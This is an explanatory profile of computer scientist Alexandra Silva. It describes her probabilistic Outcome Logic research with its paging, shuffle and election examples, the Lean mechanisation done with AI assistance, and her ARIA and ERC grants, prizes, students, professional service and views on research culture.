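Threads, the parts of a program that run at the same time, make proofs harder because the adversary can choose at every step which thread runs next, and there are soon too many possible orders to list in practice. *Probabilistic Concurrent Reasoning in Outcome Logic* (Zilberstein, Silva and Tassarotti, 2024) gives rules for proving properties of each thread separately and then combining the results.

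If two threads use separate memory and each flips a fair coin, the flips are independent, so both are heads with probability ¼. Shared memory can destroy this independence. Suppose one thread flips $x$ and then sets $y$ to 0, while the other sets $y$ to 1. The adversary can wait for the flip and then order the two assignments so that $y$ always ends up equal to $x$. Here the logic can only be used to prove that $x$ is a fair coin and $y$ is 0 or 1.

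Zilberstein and colleagues used the rules to verify a shuffle that runs in parallel. The program puts each of $n$ different items into one of two buckets at random, shuffles the buckets in separate threads, and joins them. To get a particular ordering with $k$ items in the first bucket, the program must put exactly the first $k$ items there, which has probability $1/2^n$, and then shuffle both buckets into the right order. The total probability is

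$$\sum_{k=0}^{n} \frac{1}{2^n}\cdot\frac{1}{k!}\cdot\frac{1}{(n-k)!} = \frac{1}{n!},$$

so every ordering is equally likely.

Another example is a program that fetches an entry from a database in a way meant to hide which entry the user wants. One query asks for a combination of randomly chosen entries. The other asks for the same combination, but with the wanted entry added if it was absent or removed if it was present. Combining the two answers cancels everything except the wanted entry. The theorem establishes that the program is correct, meaning that the user receives the right entry, but not that the choice stays hidden from the database.

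In this version the proofs are long even for small programs, and Zilberstein and colleagues thought verifying larger ones by hand would be infeasible. The logic also does not cover pointers, which most concurrent programs use, or protocols that finish only if every thread keeps getting a turn to run.

### An adversary who cannot see the coin flips

The adversary in these papers is adaptive, meaning it can see earlier random draws. This assumption is often too pessimistic. *Oblivious Probabilistic Outcome Logic*, which Silva published in July 2026 with Chen, Zilberstein and Andrew Myers of Cornell, presents a version for an oblivious adversary, who knows the program but must fix every choice before it runs.

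Their main example is paging, which means deciding what to keep in a small, fast memory called a cache. The example has two pages of data, 0 and 1, and the cache holds one of them, chosen at random at the start. In each of $n$ rounds the adversary requests a page. If that page is not in the cache, the program counts a miss and again chooses at random which page to keep. Otherwise nothing changes.

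An adaptive adversary can see which page is in the cache and always request the other one, so all $n$ requests miss. An oblivious adversary must choose all its requests in advance. The program picks the cached page at random at the start and after each miss, so as long as every request has missed, the next one misses with probability ½ whatever the adversary chose. The probability that all $n$ requests miss is therefore $1/2^n$, or 1/1024 for $n = 10$.

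The theorem guarantees only that there is at least one hit with probability $1 - 1/2^n$, so misses can still be common. After a hit, the cached page is the one just requested. If the adversary's list alternates between the two pages, the request after a hit therefore always misses, and about two thirds of all requests miss in the long run.

### How a random bit can leak

Fixing the choices in advance does not always keep them independent of the random draws. Chen and colleagues represent the adversary's choices as an infinite tape of numbers. Whenever the program needs a choice, it reads the next number. Consider this program:

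1. Flip a fair coin $x$.
2. If $x = 0$, let the adversary choose a bit $y$.
3. Let the adversary choose a bit $z$.

Suppose the tape begins 1, 0. If $x = 0$, the program uses the first number for $y$ and the second for $z$, so $z = 0$. If $x = 1$, it skips the second step and uses the first number for $z$, so $z = 1$. Either way $z$ equals $x$, even though the adversary wrote the tape before the coin flip. This happens because the two branches make different numbers of choices. Adding a dummy choice to the $x = 1$ branch would prevent it, because $z$ would then always come from the second number.

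The logic tracks this by marking each random value as private or leaked. A private value is independent of how much of the tape the program has read, and only private values are sure to be independent of later choices. A value can also leak in part. In one example, $x$ is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and the program's branches reveal only whether it is 3. The adversary can then match $x$ with probability $\frac13\cdot 1 + \frac23\cdot\frac12 = \frac23$. Without the leak, the probability would be $\frac13$. An adaptive adversary could match $x$ every time.

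Whether the adversary is oblivious can also determine whether a program ever stops. Chen and colleagues proved this for a simple election between two processes, Alice and Bob. The score starts at 0, and in each round the adversary chooses who runs. If Alice runs, she raises the score by 1 with probability ½. If Bob runs, he lowers it by 1 with probability ½. Alice wins at 2 and Bob at −2. An adaptive adversary can prevent a result for ever by always running whoever is behind, but an oblivious adversary cannot. Starting from 0, one process must run at least twice in three rounds, and it wins within those rounds with probability at least 1/8. The theorem guarantees a winner but not a fair election, because the adversary can still influence who wins.

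### What the computer checked

Chen and colleagues mechanised the proofs for both the general theory of the logic and the case studies in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step. They first wrote the proofs on paper, then gave the source text to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which helped translate them into Lean. Afterwards they inspected and edited the result by hand.

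Lean guarantees that the theorems follow from the definitions, which should catch the kind of mistake that the KATch team had to correct in its appendix. People still have to judge whether the definitions, including the choice of adversary, fit the real system. For example, the $1/2^n$ result does not apply if whoever sends the requests can find out which page is in the cache. The logic does not yet cover threads, where the adversary makes a choice at every step. Chen and colleagues name this as the next problem to work on.

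### The ARIA project

ARIA is putting £59 million into its Safeguarded AI programme. According to its web page, the programme aims to use fleets of AI agents to model and verify critical systems, including physical systems that computers control. One part funds theoretical work on languages for describing the world, stating safety requirements and writing proofs that a computer can check efficiently. ARIA had also planned to give £18 million to a non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning, but it cancelled that part in what it calls a "strategic pivot". It reworked another part, on products for fields such as energy networks and clinical trials, into a new one focused on applications.

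Silva's project, "Unified Automated Reasoning for Randomised Distributed Systems", is in the theory part. Its title closely matches the subject of the later Outcome Logic papers, so the grant may well support that work, but ARIA lists only the title, her name and the two universities. The algorithms verified in those papers include paging, shuffling and leader election, and none of the theorems is about an AI system.

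## Awards, students and public statements

Silva won five prizes and fellowships between 2016 and 2020. She has also received two large grants from the European Research Council (ERC), which funds basic research for the EU. Reviewers award a grant because they believe in a plan and the person proposing it, whereas specialists judging a prize for finished work can read the results. Until a funded project produces results, its grant is therefore better evidence of reputation than of achievement.

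### Prizes and fellowships

Silva won a Philip Leverhulme Prize in 2016. The Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, gives the prize to researchers who already have an international reputation and whose future career looks exceptionally promising. Each of the 30 winners that year received £100,000 to spend on research over two or three years. Wikipedia lists Silva's prize under engineering. She is a theorist, and probably won in that category because the trust had none for mathematics or computer science that year.

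Silva received the Presburger Award in 2017. The European Association for Theoretical Computer Science (EATCS) gives it each year to a young scientist, solely for outstanding contributions in published papers. The prize is only €1,000, so the award matters mainly as recognition from other theorists. Under the rules in EATCS's *Presburger Award*, anyone in the field can nominate a candidate except the candidate and their thesis advisors.

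The 2017 Presburger Award jury of Marta Kwiatkowska, Stephan Kreutzer and Jukka Suomela chose Silva unanimously. Their reasons, included in CWI's *EATCS Presburger Award 2017 for Alexandra Silva* (2017), begin with her "groundbreaking thesis" and its version of Kleene's theorem for coalgebras. In the jury's view, this made it possible to mechanise the translation between a system's states and its behaviour in much more general settings than before.

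The jury singled out her work with collaborators explaining why Brzozowski's minimisation algorithm works and extending it to other kinds of machine. They also mentioned joint work on language equivalence, resource allocation and infinitary term rewriting, which studies the endless application of rules to an expression. They credited her more recent work with "practical impact in programming languages and software defined networks", including networks with probabilistic behaviour.

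CWI announced that Silva had won for "a large part of her PhD research", but much of the work the jury praised came after her thesis. The jury's citation is good evidence that theorists valued her results and that other researchers were using them. It is weaker evidence of practical impact, because the jury named no organisation that used the work.

BCS, the British professional body for computing, gave Silva the Roger Needham Award in 2018. According to BCS's *Nominations invited for 2018 Needham Award* (2017), the award was for a distinguished contribution to computer science by a UK-based researcher within ten years of their PhD. Microsoft Research sponsored it, and the winner received £5,000 and an invitation to give a public lecture. BCS's *Roger Needham Award* lists research impact, innovation, collaborations, ethics and professional standing among the judging criteria. BCS now describes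 the award in the past tense, and the latest winner it lists is from 2023.

Silva gave her Needham lecture at the Royal Society in London on 4 June 2019. She spoke about automata learning, an interest she had developed in Nijmegen, rather than the subject of her thesis. In the BCS synopsis, *Modelling and Verification using Automata Learning*, she promised to explain how learning algorithms can help people model and verify systems and protocols, and what still kept the technique out of mainstream hardware and software verification. Bart Jacobs of Radboud University introduced her. BCS loosely calls her his former student in its report of the evening, but Jan Rutten and Marcello Bonsangue supervised her doctorate.

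By the time of the lecture, Silva was also a Royal Society Wolfson Fellow. University of Portsmouth's *Royal Society Wolfson Fellowship* describes the scheme as long-term, flexible funding for senior researchers whom a British university wants to recruit or keep. The research must be in a field that the university or department considers a strategic priority. The fellowship is competitive, so it is a sign of Silva's standing, but it also reflects UCL's research priorities.

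Silva received a Suffrage Science award in 2020, in the scheme's maths and computing section, and the ceremony was held on 6 November. Pallister profiled her for the scheme three months later. The profile is an interview, not a citation, but it gives as much space to her efforts to improve working culture as to her research.

The news on Silva's home page from June to October 2026 covers papers, conferences and a student's graduation, but no new prize. The lack of recent awards is weak evidence about the quality of her later work, because the Presburger Award is for young scientists and the Needham Award required a post in Britain, which she left in 2021.

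### The European grants

Silva's first ERC grant funded a project called "Probabilistic Foundations for Networks", or ProFoundNet. It was a Starting Grant, the ERC's scheme for early-career researchers, from the 2015 call for proposals. The grant was worth up to €1.5 million to UCL and ran from 1 April 2016 to 31 March 2021, according to Opendata, web and dolomites' *Probabilistic Foundations for Networks*, which reproduces the EU's open data.

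The project concerned software-defined networks, in which a central program sets the rules that individual devices follow. In the summary on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, Silva argued that engineers could not use existing languages for such networks to answer quantitative questions, such as how much congestion there was or how well the network would cope with failures.

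The team's final report, CORDIS's *Probabilistic Foundations for Networks*, describes two main results:

- **Probability.** The team developed ProbNetKAT, which adds random choice to NetKAT, and a tool called McNetKAT for checking programs written in it. The tool represents a program as a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities, and computes the results exactly. It can analyse networks with thousands of nodes and check their resilience to failures. It works only for programs that do not record a packet's route.
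- **Concurrency.** The team also extended NetKAT to cover several devices that process a packet at the same time, such as a firewall and an intrusion detector. They first had to develop the theory of concurrent Kleene algebra, including complete axioms and procedures for deciding equivalence.

The second grant, for "Automated Probabilistic Black-Box Verification" (AutoProbe), is a Consolidator Grant from the 2020 call, for researchers further into their careers. The project began in October 2021 with UCL as its host, which probably explains why part of Silva's group stayed in London when she moved to Cornell.

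AutoProbe is about automata learning, which researchers had already used to find bugs in bank cards and basic network protocols, according to the project summary on CORDIS. But existing algorithms could not learn models with probabilities or with several processes running at once, and Silva proposed to develop algorithms that could.

CORDIS's *Automated Probabilistic Black-Box Verification* covers the project's first 30 months, to March 2024. By then the team had built Prognosis, a tool that learns models of software for internet protocols such as TCP and QUIC. These models make it possible to compare two implementations of the same protocol or generate better tests. The team had also found a way to reuse an old model when a system changes, which clearly outperformed the best existing method in experiments where the changes were small. Another technique handles contradictory observations,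 which can arise from noise or from changes to the system during testing.

These results are useful, but the team still listed the proposal's central aim, learning algorithms for probabilistic and concurrent systems, as work for the next period. The report therefore does not yet show that the plan succeeded. Silva's 2026 paper with Tiago Ferreira and Kevin Batz on learning weighted automata is closer to that aim, though it may not belong to the project.

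### Students and research group

Pallister links the two ERC grants to the growth of Silva's group at UCL. In March 2022, Silva listed 20 past and present doctoral students and nine postdocs on her CV. The 20 include students she supervised jointly or as second supervisor. For one of them, Young-Joo Moon, who finished in 2011, the CV names two other people as the formal supervisors. The figure is therefore best read as the number of doctorates Silva helped with.

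Some people worked with Silva at more than one stage of their careers. Gerco van Heerdt wrote his bachelor's thesis under her in 2014, was her doctoral student from 2016 to 2020 and then became a postdoc in her group. Louis Parlant came from Lyon as a master's intern in 2013 and returned for a doctorate in 2016.

Tobias Kappé completed his PhD at UCL in 2020 under Silva and Fabio Zanasi. He worked with Silva on guarded KAT and the Kleene algebra textbook. After his PhD, he held research posts at Cornell and the University of Amsterdam. Leiden University now lists him as an assistant professor, and he still works on equational reasoning about programs.

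Heidy Khlaaf moved further from Silva's own subjects. Silva and Nir Piterman supervised her doctorate, which she finished in 2018. She won awards for the first automated algorithm for checking programs against requirements in CTL*, a logic for describing how a program may behave over time. She is now Chief AI Scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society. According to her staff page there, *Heidy Khlaaf*, she has audited safety-critical systems from drones to nuclear power plants and led the safety evaluation of OpenAI's programming model Codex.

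Justin Hsu, a postdoc with Silva from September 2017 to March 2018, shared the Presburger Award in 2024. He worked with her for only about six months, so the award reflects his work more than her supervision. Noam Zilberstein, the lead author of most of the Outcome Logic papers, was a staff software engineer at Facebook before Silva became his PhD advisor, according to a talk announcement from the University of Chicago. Ferreira received his PhD in July 2026.

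In *Interview with Alexandra Silva, Recipient of the 2017 Presburger Award*, Silva said she found leading a group exciting but the responsibility overwhelmed her at times. She wanted its members to know that she was always available and that they could also get help from anyone else in the team. They used a shared online chat to discuss everything from the completeness of Kleene algebra to how to make image recognition software mistake a puppy for fried chicken.

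In October 2026 Silva wrote on her website that she could no longer answer individual emails from prospective students. She asked them to apply to Cornell's PhD programme and name her as a possible advisor.

### Professional service

Silva has helped run many conferences in her field. In 2021 she and Rustan Leino chaired the programme committee of CAV, a conference on computer-aided verification. A programme committee decides which papers a conference accepts. She co-chaired two other programme committees that year, and in 2026 she and Robbert Krebbers chaired the one for ECOOP, a conference on object-oriented programming. She was also general chair of the 2022 Federated Logic Conference (FLoC), which brings several logic conferences together.

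She has served on the executive committees of two groups within the Association for Computing Machinery, the main international society for computer scientists. She was secretary of SIGLOG, its group for logic, until 2018, and joined the committee of SIGPLAN, its group for programming languages, in 2021. She has also helped choose the winners of several dissertation prizes.

Much of her service has been for younger researchers. She was one of the main founders of the Logic Mentoring Workshop, which takes place alongside LICS, a leading conference on logic in computer science. She helped organise it in 2016 and chaired its steering committee from 2017 to 2020. She also chaired a mentoring workshop for programming languages in 2020.

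### Statements on research and working culture

Silva told Pallister in 2021 that someone anywhere in the world could replace one line of code and make a program behave completely differently from what people expect. She thought the need for automatic ways to detect such changes would keep growing. She called her own contribution "a little piece in a massive puzzle" and described her approach, which is also the idea behind her thesis, as building a general toolbox. Designers of a programming language should be able to choose the methods that suit its features and use them to extend the language or verify programs in it.

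Silva gives her students some freedom to choose what they work on. She thinks it is counterproductive to force someone towards a milestone that does not interest them, because they will eventually become too frustrated. "Life is too short for sad science," she told Pallister, though she accepted that researchers sometimes have to do things they would rather not. She bases this view on her own group, whose members "come back with excitement about something". In 2017 she had given students similar advice, adding that their first topic need not define them because academics can change direction.

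Silva has also spoken about hostility towards women in computer science. In both interviews she said she had felt no such problem as a PhD student or postdoc, and in 2017 she gave much of the credit to Rutten, Bonsangue and Dexter Kozen. After she became a faculty member, several male colleagues were hostile, and one told her she had got her first faculty job only because she was a woman. She said she believed that day that her career was over. She did not name the colleague or say where it happened.

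Four years later she told Pallister that small slights had become more common as she became more senior. For example, people would ignore her idea at the start of a meeting and then call it brilliant when someone else suggested it at the end. She had worked with a career coach on handling such incidents, but said they still affected her happiness.

When Prakash Panangaden invited Silva to join SIGLOG's executive committee, she pushed for anti-harassment policies at its conferences. In the 2017 interview she was unsure what advice to give on attracting female students, beyond making the community more welcoming. She named Catuscia Palamidessi and Kwiatkowska, who had chaired the Presburger jury, as role models.

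By 2021 she had a more definite proposal, to train colleagues as allies who speak up for people in a minority. She argued that employers bring women into a team and then expect them to adapt to habits that formed without them, even how the team takes its lunch breaks. She called it a mistake to leave minorities to do all the work of changing the culture.

Silva trained as an instructor and helped run three-hour Ally Skills workshops at FLoC in 2018 and at the programming languages conference POPL. Participants worked through practical situations, such as how to respond when a colleague makes a bad joke. She said that people appreciated the examples and that she had become much quicker to react. Her account suggests that the training can help individuals, but does not show whether it changes a workplace.

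Silva's main public activity on AI is co-organising the Cornell Thought Summit on AI and Formal Methods, planned for 19–21 January 2027 in Ithaca. She makes no statement about AI risk on her home page or in either interview.
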